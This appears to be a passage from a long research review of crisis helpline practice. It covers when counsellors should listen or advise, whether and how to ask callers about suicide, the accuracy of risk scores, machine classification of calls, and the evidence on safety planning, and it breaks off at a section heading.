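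Some apparent lessons then disappeared. Counsellors used more positive language in conversations that went well, but this was largely because of the texters and the circumstances. Counsellors who habitually wrote longer messages or echoed the texter's words still tended to get better ratings. The result on echoing conflicts with Althoff's, although Althoff's team looked only at the first reply to the texter's description of their situation and used a different survey question. Advice to avoid the texter's own words therefore has weak support. Even the results that held up are about which counsellors should be given more conversations. Counsellors who write longer messages may also be more attentive, and teaching others to write longer messages might not make them more attentive.

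### Moments when the reply matters

An average pace can also hide a few exchanges that decide how a conversation goes. To find them, *Hanging in the Balance* (Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) used a language model to write ten likely replies at each point in a conversation. A second model estimated, for each reply, how likely the texter was to leave before the end. The paper calls a point pivotal if these estimates varied widely. Counsellors took about 7.5 seconds longer to answer at pivotal points, which suggests that they found these moments harder.

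Pivotal moments often came when texters didn't know what to do, asked for advice or disclosed something important. The model scored "What should I do now?" as pivotal but not "I've been planning to do this for at least a week", even though the second message sounds more dangerous, because the score reflects only whether the choice of reply might drive the texter away. A required question can therefore be essential for safety even when the model scores the moment as unimportant.

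Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting from Downturns*, looked at conversations that ended badly and identified the counsellor's reply after which the predicted risk of the texter leaving rose most. Suicidal statements and "need someone to talk to" were especially common just before these replies. One counsellor answered a suicidal texter by praising them in general terms for being open and asking for their first name. Later in their career, the same counsellor answered a similar message by offering support and asking what had happened recently. This counsellor's results improved over time, but 36% of the experienced volunteers in the study did not improve at all.

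Whether a person feels better in their next message is a poor measure of a reply. In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the emotions in 2,478 text conversations with Black texters about grief. Distress tended to fall after the volunteer gave information or suggestions, and to rise slightly after questions and paraphrases. The researchers point out that a question often invites the person to say more about what hurts. Politeness could also explain part of the difference, because people tend to thank someone who offers a resource, and gratitude was scored as low distress.

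Gong and colleagues also sorted the conversations by how distress changed from beginning to end. They found five patterns, including early relief, late relief and distress that never lifted, each covering roughly a fifth of the conversations. A service that expected every conversation to follow the average curve would misjudge most of them.

### A script for the order

Phase models turn findings about when to listen and when to solve problems into a fixed order of steps. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* describes the Five-Phase Model that the Dutch helpline 113 Suicide Prevention normally uses. The steps are to build rapport, clarify the person's story, set a goal, work it out and close the conversation. The Dutch children's helpline developed the model to structure online conversations. *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*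 describes a similar sequence for a chatbot, from soothing the person to obtaining a commitment.

One counsellor might clarify the story of the person who has lost a job by asking about the day of the dismissal, and another by following up a remark about the person's wife. Both must hold back advice until they understand the problem, which protects callers like Joe from premature solutions. There is little evidence that the order of the phases itself helps, because none of these researchers assigned counsellors to different orders. The trial of the Dutch model compared it with motivational interviewing, a different counselling method, rather than with the same phases in another order.

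The order changes when someone is in immediate danger. Crisis Text Line trains its counsellors to begin a risk assessment at once if a texter may be suicidal, and 30% of conversations include one. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil compared these conversations with the rest and found that counsellors did more to move them forwards in the first fifth, but also stayed closer to the texter's words at every stage. In one example from the paper, a counsellor opens the assessment by asking what a texter means by "giving up", a phrase the texter has just used.

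Designers can write a safety exception into a rule against early advice. In *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), researchers instructed a language model to play a crisis counsellor and avoid early advice "unless there is a clear safety concern". The model still has to judge whether a safety concern is clear, as a human counsellor would.

A phase model also fits badly when the caller only wants to be heard. Someone whose child has died may have no problem that a counsellor can help to solve, and a counsellor who asks for a goal could seem not to have understood. *Co-creating a program theory and evaluability assessment* describes a more flexible approach at an Irish youth service. Staff set a focus for each 50-minute chat but let the young person lead in choosing it, and some ask what the person expects from the session. Being heard could then be the goal. Cutting the listening short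 may not save time, since staff at Crisis Text Line have noticed that texters who feel their concerns went unaddressed tend to return to them, which makes the conversation longer.

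## Asking about suicide

Services can let counsellors choose when to move from listening to planning, but letting them choose whether to ask about suicide is riskier. A caller who has lost a job may talk for half an hour about money and their marriage without mentioning a wish to die, and a counsellor who doesn't ask has to guess whether the caller is suicidal.

### When helpers didn't ask

Mishara's silent monitors found that American helpers often relied on guesswork, never asking about suicidal thoughts in 50.5% of the crisis calls they analysed. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) reports that in 46% of the 474 calls where the subject did come up, the helper asked nothing about means. Helpers knew that 159 callers were considering suicide and had settled on a method, but asked only 30 of them whether an attempt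 was already under way.

Some of the worst lapses had little to do with assessment. Marginal Revolution's *Suicide help lines* (2007) reports that 72 callers hung up after helpers left them on hold, and that helpers screamed at or were rude to 76. Requiring helpers to ask about suicide would not have prevented the rudeness. An attempt was evidently in progress in 33 calls, but helpers made only six efforts at rescue. In some cases they made none because the caller broke off contact.

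Many of these helpers were already supposed to ask about suicide, so too much discretion doesn't fully explain the missing questions. Joiner and colleagues note that the assessments fell short of procedures that the centres' own directors had mandated. The study therefore shows what can happen when centres don't enforce their rules. For this reason, the monitoring team's report, *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), recommends quality assurance as well as standardised practices.

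In a follow-up of 801 callers whom staff had classed as non-suicidal, 52 (6.5%) said weeks later that they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called. The share rises to nearly 12% in *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* when it includes thoughts that came after the call. Of the 52, 27 said they had told the counsellor about their thoughts, and Joiner and colleagues report that the centres had not assessed the risk for any of them. A direct question might have prompted the other 25 to disclose their thoughts, but the 27 who had already done so needed the counsellor to follow up on what they said.

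Helpers who ask only the callers who show signs of risk are relying on signs that are open to interpretation. Hunt, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk*, had 137 Australian crisis workers rate how strongly 11 signs pointed to suicide, once for male callers and once for female callers. The workers grouped the signs somewhat differently by gender. They linked recklessness with anger in men, and withdrawal and heavier drinking or drug use with mood changes and poor sleep in women. These were survey ratings, not decisions on live calls, but they suggest that a helper's hunch about whom to ask depends partly on whether the caller sounds male or female. Waiting for callers to say they are suicidal is no safer, because in a review that Hunt and colleagues cite, about half of the people who died by suicide had never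 directly said so.

### What a rule changed in California

In 2007, the Lifeline began requiring its centres to ask every caller about suicide. Seven years later, Ramchand, Jaycox and colleagues monitored 241 calls at ten Californian centres, some inside the network and some outside it (*Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines*, 2016). Hoffberg and colleagues report how often helpers asked.

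| Helper asked about | Lifeline centres | Other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Current suicidal thoughts | 77% | 52% |
| Recent suicidal thoughts | 31% | 16% |
| Past attempts | 27% | 10% |

The rule probably explains some of this gap. Helpers outside the network asked about current suicidal thoughts roughly as often as American helpers had in 2003 and 2004, before the standards existed. Only helpers at centres bound by the rule asked much more often.

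But nobody assigned centres to the network, and they differed in other ways. *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* (Acosta, Whitley and colleagues, 2017) describes a San Francisco line that also calls elderly and disabled people to check on them, and a Contra Costa centre that answers calls about local services, child abuse and grief. The share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% to 57% across the ten monitored centres. Where hardly any callers are suicidal, helpers may get out of the habit of asking, whether or not a rule requires it. Centres that join a national suicide prevention network may also have already been more committed to asking. With only ten centres, two or three unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

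Even with a rule, helpers at network centres in the Californian study did not ask about current suicidal thoughts in 23% of calls, although they knew that someone might be listening. Some of these may not be failures, because under the monitoring guidelines from RAND, the research organisation that ran the study, helpers need not ask if the caller volunteers the answer. Callers at network centres were also more likely to become less distressed during the call, but the study does not establish that asking was the reason.

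### What counsellors must ask, and what they may choose

The 2007 standards were a response to the monitoring results. Joiner and colleagues, who helped write them, explain what each of the four required areas adds to an assessment. The desire to die is common among distressed people and is a weak indicator of risk by itself. Capability includes past attempts, intoxication, access to means and a loss of the fear that stops most people from acting. Intent includes plans, preparations and a stated intention to die. Buffers are whatever holds the person back, such as somebody in the house, plans for the future or the connection with the counsellor. Desire is more concerning when combined with capability or intent. Many centres' assessments already covered most of this but often left out intent.

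Centres could keep their own questionnaires if these covered all four areas, and counsellors did not have to go through every item in what Joiner and colleagues call a "rote, survey-like manner". The standards rested on expert agreement and research on the individual risk factors, but nobody had tested the framework as a whole.

In 2024, the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* replaced the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Suicide Risk Assessment Standards* (2007). The table compares their opening questions.

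| | 2007 standards | 2024 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts of suicide | "Are you thinking of suicide?" and "Have you thought about suicide in the last two months?" | "Have you had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today?" |
| Past attempts | "Have you ever attempted to kill yourself?" | Covered later, if the caller reports suicidal thoughts |
| Attempt in progress | Covered later, in the full assessment | "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?" |
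| Status | Asking about suicide required, these three questions recommended | Both questions required, but not word for word |

The new second question addresses one of the worst gaps found in the monitoring study, which was that helpers rarely checked whether an attempt had begun. However, the new opening questions would not reveal a suicide attempt from years ago if the caller denied any recent thoughts of suicide. Under the old recommendations, that caller would still have received a full assessment.

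If the caller answers yes to the first question, the counsellor must assess the same four areas as before, covering certain essential elements every time and exploring others only where they seem relevant. If the caller answers yes to the second, the counsellor must find out at once whether the caller is in immediate danger. The guide to the policy, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages in a chat, so that a counsellor doesn't spend half an hour exploring a job loss while an attempt is under way. Counsellors can otherwise choose their words, as long as they learn about the past few days, the present and anything the caller has already done.

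Local centres can limit that freedom. Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures* includes both questions in the form counsellors use to record the call. This makes the questions hard to forget, but it may encourage counsellors to read them out.

Samaritans volunteers also ask about suicidal feelings, though the caller otherwise leads the conversation. A direct question is compatible with nondirective listening because it doesn't tell the caller what to do. Samaritans and 988 differ more in what happens after a caller says yes. A 988 counsellor is then required to cover a list of areas, while a Samaritans volunteer mainly gives the caller room to talk about wanting to die.

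### Whether asking does harm

Some people fear that the question will upset callers or plant the idea of suicide. Several research teams have looked for such harm by pooling studies in which researchers asked participants about suicide. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) combines 13 articles and reports no significant harm. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) examined distress, suicidal thoughts and attempts, and also did not find that asking made people worse. It covers 20 samples with 13,192 participants, according to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research.

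*What's the harm in asking* makes the most direct comparison, pooling eight studies of people who were or were not asked about suicide. Asking had no statistically significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-injury or distress, either immediately or later. The paper's strongest evidence came from randomised trials.

A third of the monitored Californian calls came from repeat callers, who may hear the same question every time, so the effect of repeated asking matters too. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* followed patients through four weeks of frequent surveys. In the first two weeks, suicidal thoughts became very slightly less severe as the surveys went on (a coefficient of −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to −0.02). In the second two weeks, the coefficient was −0.03 and the interval included zero. The patients might have improved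 slightly anyway, so this is better evidence that the surveys did no large harm than that they helped. A few participants gave negative feedback.

The question may still harm some callers. An average can hide a few people who react badly, and research participants have agreed to answer questions, whereas a caller may have rung about something else. A trial that randomly withheld the question from crisis callers would be hard to justify. Still, researchers have repeatedly looked for harm from asking and not found it, while the follow-up of supposedly non-suicidal callers identified suicidal people whom helpers had missed. These findings make a strong case for requiring the question, whether or not the answer predicts who will die.

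### The same question, asked in two ways

Suppose the caller who has lost a job says, "They'd all be better off without me." One counsellor replies, "OK, I have to check this with everybody. No thoughts of suicide in the past few days?" The caller says no, and the counsellor asks about the next item. Another replies, "You feel they'd be better off without you. Are you thinking about suicide?" The caller says, "I don't know. I just want it all to stop." The counsellor asks what that has been like today, and a little later asks whether the caller has done anything to hurt themselves.

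Two counsellors can both ask about suicide but word the question differently. The best evidence that the wording matters comes from psychiatric clinics. McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017), in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, studied video recordings of 319 outpatient appointments in Britain and found 83 exchanges about suicidal thoughts. Every psychiatrist opened with a yes/no question. Three-quarters of these questions leaned towards a no, like "No thoughts of harming yourself?" The rest leaned towards a yes, like "Do you feel life is not worth living?"

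| Patient's answer | 62 questions leaning towards no | 21 questions leaning towards yes |
|---|---|---|
| No | 66% | 43% |
| Yes | 10% | 38% |
| A longer account, neither yes nor no | 24% | 19% |

Psychiatrists may have sensed which patients were suicidal and phrased the question to match. McCabe and colleagues found no significant link between the phrasing and patients' symptom scores, but with so few patients they could easily have missed one. They conclude that negative phrasing biases patients towards saying no and that positive phrasing does not bias them towards saying yes. The second claim is weakly supported, because the study had no neutral question for comparison. About nine in ten of the patients had schizophrenia or a related diagnosis, so the percentages may not apply to crisis lines.

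A randomised trial cited by McCabe and colleagues supports the idea that small changes in wording matter. Doctors who asked patients whether they had "some" other concerns uncovered more concerns than doctors who asked about "any". By that reasoning, the phrase "any thoughts of suicide" in the first 988 question slightly encourages people to answer no, while the 2007 question "Are you thinking of suicide?" does not. No study has compared the two questions on a crisis line.

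Letting psychiatrists choose their wording did not work especially well for these patients. Of the 35 psychiatrists, 24 used the negative wording every time. A service could reasonably script this one question to avoid that habit. A form is also not necessarily worse than a conversation at bringing out suicidal thoughts. McCabe and colleagues cite a study in which patients played down their suicidal thoughts more when a clinician asked about them than when they filled in a self-report.

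Fixed wording is less useful when a patient doesn't answer yes or no. One woman, in tears, told her psychiatrist that she would sometimes like it all to stop. The psychiatrist asked again whether she had had suicidal thoughts, and she said she didn't really know. The psychiatrist suggested that she had never done anything to harm herself. She agreed, and the psychiatrist said "okay" and moved on to other symptoms.

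## Scoring the answers

A questionnaire would have covered that woman's answer. The screening version of the Columbia scale opens by asking whether the person has wished to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up. The scale's guidelines rate the risk as low if the person says yes but has not thought about how they would kill themselves, moderate if they have thought about it, and high if they intend to act or have recently attempted suicide.

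Sorting people into levels like these is called risk stratification, and it is separate from asking the questions. A counsellor can ask every required question and use the answers to plan for the coming night without assigning the caller a level. Studies of whether asking does harm therefore can't show whether the levels are accurate.

### Why most alarms are false

Three numbers measure how well a tool sorts people by risk. Sensitivity is the share flagged as high risk among people who later attempt suicide. Specificity is the share not flagged among people who do not. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who later attempt suicide, and it depends heavily on how common attempts are.

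In an invented example, 10,000 people call a crisis line and 50 of them later attempt suicide. The line uses a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Later attempt | No attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 40 | 1,990 | 2,030 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 7,960 | 7,970 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 2,030 flagged callers make an attempt, a positive predictive value of about 2%. Ten attempts come from the group that the tool calls low risk. If p is the share of all callers who will make an attempt, the general formula is:

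positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

When few callers attempt suicide, false alarms far outnumber attempts, even if the false-alarm rate is modest. If one caller in ten made an attempt, the same tool would have a positive predictive value of about 31%.

The flag is still informative, because flagged callers are about 16 times as likely to make an attempt as the others. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) overlooks this when it states that tools with a positive predictive value below 5% are "wrong over 95% of the time". The invented tool classifies 8,000 of the 10,000 callers correctly, but this is not a strong reason to use it, since a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 9,950 correctly.

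### How accurate real tools are

*Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies that sorted patients by risk and then counted suicides. Of the 315,309 people studied, 3,114 died by suicide. The odds of suicide were 4.84 times as high in the high-risk groups as in the lower-risk groups, but only 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide over about five years, and 44% of the suicides were in the lower-risk groups. Newer tools did no better than older ones, and combining many risk factors worked little better than using a single one, such as earlier self-harm. Studies with strong results also seemed more likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the odds ratio to 3.18. *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* (Beezhold, Porter and colleagues, 2025) reports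 that a later meta-analysis by Large's team found a positive predictive value below 2% for psychiatric inpatients.

Suicidal thoughts are a weak predictor by themselves. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues combined 71 studies in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (2019) and found that about 60% of people who later died by suicide had not expressed such thoughts at an earlier assessment. Suicide plans were more strongly associated with suicide than a wish to die was. This supports the order of the Columbia questions, but only six studies looked at plans or a wish to die.

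Two Swedish teams tested the Columbia scale. Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022, *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*) followed 18,684 patients screened with the short version at Stockholm's psychiatric emergency department. Thirteen patients died by suicide within a week and 107 within a year. The best cut-off was having thought about a method of suicide. Of the 3,776 patients known to have reached that cut-off, seven died by suicide within a week, or about one in 540. Lindh, Waern and colleagues (2018, *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours*) used the full scale with 804 adults who had recently harmed themselves. Over the next six months, 165 of them attempted suicide.

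| Test and group | Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tools, psychiatric patients | Suicide, about five years | 56% | 79% | 5.5% |
| Suicidal thoughts, psychiatric patients | Later suicide | 46% | 81% | 3.9% |
| Suicidal thoughts, other groups | Later suicide | 22% | 96% | 0.3% |
| Columbia screener, emergency patients | Suicide within a week | 57% | 76% | 0.2% (calculated) |
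| Full Columbia scale, after self-harm | Attempt within six months | 69% | 54% | 28% (calculated) |

The full Columbia scale has by far the highest positive predictive value in the table, but it was poor at distinguishing patients who went on to attempt suicide from those who didn't. About 21% of all the patients made an attempt, so flagging patients at random would have given the same positive predictive value. The Stockholm screener's positive predictive value, by contrast, was limited by how few deaths there were in the first week. Bjureberg and colleagues calculate that even a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have had a positive predictive value of 1.3%.

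*Beyond risk* (Greiner, Huber and colleagues, 2025) cites the Stockholm study as one of several that found "negligible discrimination", which is too harsh a description. The screener scored 0.72 for suicide within a week and 0.62 within a year, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It did better over the week, the period that matters most in a crisis, although that estimate is rough because it is based on 13 deaths. Staff also didn't treat the risk levels as binding, and immediately admitted 28% of the patients whose answers put them at low risk and only 51% of those at high risk.

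None of these studies followed crisis-line callers. At the yearly suicide rate among older men who used the Hong Kong helpline, the invented tool would have a positive predictive value for suicide of about 0.3%. Large's team also found no studies that followed patients for less than a month, whereas a counsellor has to decide what to do that night. Asking whether the caller has already taken some action today doesn't require a prediction, so the poor record of risk tools is not an argument against asking.

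### England turns against risk levels

NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, rejected both scores and levels in September 2022. Its guideline *Self-harm* (2022) advises professionals not to use them to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who can go home. The guideline is not mandatory, and many services went on using risk levels. In April 2025, NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) called static risk stratification "unacceptable" and set out a replacement for all mental health practitioners in England. One parent who advised on the guidance had lost a son the day after an assessment consisting of "three crude questions from a checklist" rated him low risk.

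NHS England wants a formulation instead of a risk level. A formulation is a shared account of what the person is struggling with and what makes them more or less likely to act on suicidal impulses. Its example is Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed. He is more likely to act when he drinks, has a migraine or feels like a burden. His brother, exercise and hopes for a new business make him safer. The formulation then informs a safety plan.

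Much of the case for this change rests on the finding that 80% of people who die by suicide while in contact with British mental health services were rated low or no risk at their last contact. NHS England takes this as showing that ratings don't work, but that conclusion also requires knowing what share of all patients have such a rating. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 patients die by suicide, 80 of them rated low or no risk. If 80,000 patients have that rating, patients with and without it die at the same rate, and the ratings are worthless. If 95,000 have it, the death rate is about 0.08% among them and 0.4% among the other 5,000, nearly five times as high.

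Treatment can also skew the figure. If a high rating brings extra care and that care prevents some deaths, a larger share of the remaining deaths will be among patients with low ratings, making the ratings look less accurate than they were. A rating may also have been reasonable when the clinician made it, since suicidal impulses can change within minutes. The figure is still a strong argument against turning people away because of a low rating, since most of the deaths are in that group.

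### Probabilities instead of levels

*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) is the main defence of prediction. Seyedsalehi and Fazel agree that categories are crude, since two people with scores just above and below a cut-off get different labels and perhaps different care. They prefer to give each person a probability, as doctors do for heart disease. Their example is OxSATS, an 11-item calculator that Fazel helped to develop using records of more than 37,000 people in Sweden who had gone to hospital after self-harm. It estimates the chance of suicide within a year and scored 0.77 at distinguishing those who died from those who did not, about as well as leading models predict outcomes for hospital patients with COVID-19. Probabilities, unlike risk levels, can also be checked against actual death rates. Those from OxSATS were reasonably well calibrated,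 which means that close to one in a hundred people given a 1% risk should die by suicide within the year.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel also argue that a positive predictive value is neither good nor bad until someone decides what to do with the flag. They recommend measuring net benefit, which sets the cost of false alarms against the value of true ones. Counted in people, it is:

net benefit = true alarms − false alarms × t / (1 − t)

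Here t is the lowest probability of an attempt at which the service would want to act. If the response is a friendly follow-up call, the service might set t at 1%. Each false alarm then counts 1/99 as much as a true one, so the 1,990 false alarms in the invented example offset about 20 of the 40 true ones and leave a clear gain. If the response is a police visit and the service sets t at 5%, each false alarm counts 1/19 as much as a true one. The same false alarms would then offset about 105 true ones, more than the 40 there are, so acting on the flag does more harm than good. In an American analysis that Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite, safety planning with phone calls was worth its cost if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, given a specificity of 95%.

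The choice of cut-off can matter as much as the choice of tool. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, the better of two models scored 0.81 at predicting an attempt within 90 days, and the existing screening scored 0.66. But at cut-offs where each caught 35% of attempts, staff would have had to evaluate 50 patients per attempt caught using the model and 39 using the screening, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's advantage was that staff could lower its cut-off to catch 90% of attempts, though they would then have to evaluate 189 patients per attempt caught.

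Critics doubt that services will respond to flags so carefully. Lundahl (2025), in *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, argues that assessments survive partly because they reassure staff and the public that somebody is doing something. A high rating pushes doctors who fear blame towards compulsory admission, which may not prevent suicide and could increase the risk for some patients. Lundahl accepts that a low positive predictive value could be tolerable if the response were helpful and harmless, but says it often isn't. The two sides disagree more about what happens after a flag than about the arithmetic. A trial could settle that, but Seyedsalehi and Fazel know of none that has tested whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

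*Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2026) criticises NICE for drawing firm conclusions against prediction tools from a review that included very little evidence. The paper may be right about the review, but that would not show that the tools help.

Some opponents of suicide prediction think the English guidance hasn't gone far enough. In *Risk is dead. Long live risk*, Huber, Greiner and colleagues (2025) welcome the end of risk levels but object that clinicians must still write a "risk formulation", which the guidance doesn't define. They fear that clinicians will keep trying to predict suicide under a new name, and would rather formulations dealt with distress and need. Lundahl adds that formulations draw on the same factors as the old scales.

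They have a point, since saying that Jamil is more likely to act when he drinks is a prediction. But it helps with planning by comparing Jamil with himself at other times, without ranking him against other patients. Staff still have to rank patients when they decide who needs help first. NHS England tells practitioners not to describe anyone as high risk, yet suggests that they tell colleagues, "I'm very concerned about their safety today." This is more honest because it gives a time and makes clear whose opinion it is, but a colleague with one free appointment will probably treat it as a high rating.

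### Judgement without a scale

Dropping the scales would improve predictions only if clinicians predicted better without them, and there is little sign that they do. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarises a study of people who had harmed themselves, in which most scales did no better than ratings by clinicians or the patients themselves, and some did considerably worse. So a scale may add little to a clinician's opinion, and either may add little to asking patients how likely they think they are to act.

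The review *Suicide risk assessment* describes a meta-analysis of 365 studies in which no single risk factor predicted suicidal behaviour much better than chance. It notes that this is not a fair test of clinicians, who form an impression from many things at once. But *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment across health professionals* (Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which trained clinicians also predicted suicide only slightly better than chance. Psychotherapists who read the same case descriptions often disagreed about the level of risk, especially in the middle of the range.

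Torino and colleagues have published the plan for the CARE study, which will test whether the Columbia scale helps people judge risk more consistently. It will recruit ten groups in Italy, from psychiatrists and nurses to members of the public. Each participant will read six short case descriptions, two for each level of risk, and another six two weeks later. A randomly chosen half will get about five minutes of training and use the scale, while the others will rely on their own judgement.

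The study will measure agreement, not accuracy, because the cases have no later outcome to predict. The half using the Columbia scale will choose from three levels, while the other half will give a rating from 1 to 9. People agree more easily when they have fewer options, so the scale could appear to improve consistency even if it didn't change anyone's thinking. And since the training comes with the scale, any real improvement could be due to either.

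### Sorting calls by machine

Researchers have begun to train language models to sort helpline calls by risk. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from Lebanon's national helpline. A call counted as high risk if the operator had recorded on the Columbia scale that the caller had thought about a suicide method, intended to act or had a plan. In a test on 60 calls, the best model, which used English translations, correctly flagged 16 of the 18 high-risk calls and wrongly flagged six others, a positive predictive value of 73%.

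That is far above any figure for predicting suicide, for two reasons. First, high-risk calls made up 30% of the sample. If they made up 5%, the figure would fall to about 25% at the same sensitivity and specificity. Second, and more importantly, the model was predicting what the operator had written down, not what the caller went on to do. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that at best it reproduces the operators' judgement, including their mistakes. The sample also excluded calls shorter than five minutes or longer than ten.

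Chiba, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*, sorted 154 calls to a Chinese hotline into no crisis, low crisis and medium-to-high crisis. Their model matched the experts' labels in 80.5% of calls, compared with 45.5% for a general-purpose model not trained on the task. The transcripts given to their model included notes on the caller's voice, such as sobbing or trembling. Without these notes, its accuracy was 76.4%.

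Both teams adapted open models released in 2024, so newer models may well match the labels more closely. But closer agreement with an operator or an expert won't make that person's rating a better predictor of who will attempt suicide. Ma and colleagues suggest more modest uses, such as picking out calls for a supervisor to review or reminding an operator to complete the assessment.

The best models were better at recognising high-risk calls than calls in which the caller only wished to be dead or had vague thoughts of suicide. Callers tend to talk about a plan directly, while milder suicidal thoughts sound much like ordinary distress. The transcripts probably also contain the operators' questions and the callers' replies, which would make a high-risk call easier to spot. If the operator never asks about suicide, a model or a human listener has only the caller's unprompted remarks to go on.

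## Safety plans, referrals and emergency dispatch

The counsellor has to decide what happens next even when the caller's level of risk is uncertain. The two may draw up a safety plan, which has fixed headings that the caller fills in. Or the counsellor may refer the caller elsewhere, which is mostly a matter of discretion, and arrange to ring back if the caller consents. If the caller seems about to attempt suicide, the counsellor may send police or an ambulance. The Lifeline sets an order of preference for emergency responses but leaves the counsellor to judge how great the danger is.

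### Filling in a safety plan

The best-known version is the Safety Planning Intervention, which Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed for patients in clinics and hospitals. It has six steps, which the caller who has lost a job might fill in like this:

| Step | What the caller might say |
|---|---|
| Warning signs that suicidal thoughts are coming | "Lying awake adding up the bills" |
| Ways to cope alone | "Walking the dog" |
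| People and places that offer distraction | "Watching football at my brother's" |
| People to ask for help | "My brother, if I tell him what's going on" |
| Professional and emergency help | "My doctor, or 988 again" |
| Safer surroundings | "My brother can look after anything I might use" |

The brother appears under both distraction and help because the third step only requires company, while the fourth requires telling someone about the crisis. A counsellor could complete the fourth step faster by suggesting the caller's wife. But the caller can't yet face telling her about the job, so the completed plan would be useless.

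### Whether plans prevent attempts

In 2018, Stanley, Brown and colleagues compared suicidal emergency patients who made a safety plan and received follow-up calls with patients who received usual care. *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that suicidal behaviour was about 45% lower over six months in the first group. The study had more than 1,000 patients but did not randomise them, so the groups may have differed from the start. The first group received both the plan and the calls, so the study can't separate their effects.

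*Safety Planning-Type Interventions for Suicide Prevention* (Nuij, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2021) pooled six studies with 3,536 participants. The risk of suicidal behaviour was 43% lower with safety planning (relative risk 0.57, 95% interval 0.41 to 0.80), but suicidal thoughts did not change significantly. One person avoided suicidal behaviour for every 16 who received the intervention, which implies a risk of about 15% without safety planning and 8% with it. If only 2% of a crisis line's callers would otherwise attempt suicide, the same relative benefit would mean that about 116 callers need a safety plan for one of them to avoid an attempt.

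The pooled studies also tested more than a safety plan form. One of the larger randomised trials combined crisis postcards with case management, and another tested a brief therapy. House (2022), in a letter also titled *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, calls the conclusions too optimistic, partly because some of the studies did not clearly define suicidal behaviour. House also points to signs of publication bias.

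Weinstock and colleagues' own trial is stronger because it randomised people. It recruited 800 people in two American jails who had recently attempted suicide or intended to, and followed the 655 who were released. Everyone received monitoring and emergency referral for a year. Half were also assigned to a safety planning session in jail, followed by calls from the same clinician after release. This half had 42% fewer suicide events (attempts, preparations and suicide-related hospital stays) than the other half, and 55% fewer attempts.

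However, about 55% of the safety planning group had at least one suicide event, compared with 53% of the others. The benefit came from fewer repeated events. Twelve people in the safety planning group had ten or more, compared with 27 in the other group. The result held when the researchers limited the influence of extreme counts, so a few outliers don't explain it. This pattern suggests that planning did more to reduce repeated crises than to prevent a first one after release. People averaged only 2.4 of the intended four or more calls. Better problem-solving, a stronger sense of belonging and greater use of treatment each explained little of the benefit.

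Evidence for adolescents is much weaker. Albaum, Irwin and colleagues (2025) pooled five studies in *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* and found no significant reduction in suicide attempts. The relative risk was 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 8.88, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm. Some comparison groups also received parts of a safety plan, which would make a benefit harder to detect.

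Two reviews from March 2026 cover brief help more broadly and seem to disagree. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) found that such help reduced the odds of another attempt by 28% across 23 trials. *Acute‐Phase Interventions After Self‐Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence* (Roncete, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) found no type of treatment that significantly reduced repeated self-harm. But the second review included self-harm without suicidal intent, analysed each type of treatment separately and used a more cautious statistical method. It did find fewer suicides more than a year after brief contact, such as calls or postcards, although this result comes from only a handful of trials.

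All these studies concern patients or people leaving jail. A crisis counsellor has never met the caller and may have only 15 minutes, so the size of any benefit on a crisis line is unknown.

### Safety plans on 988 calls

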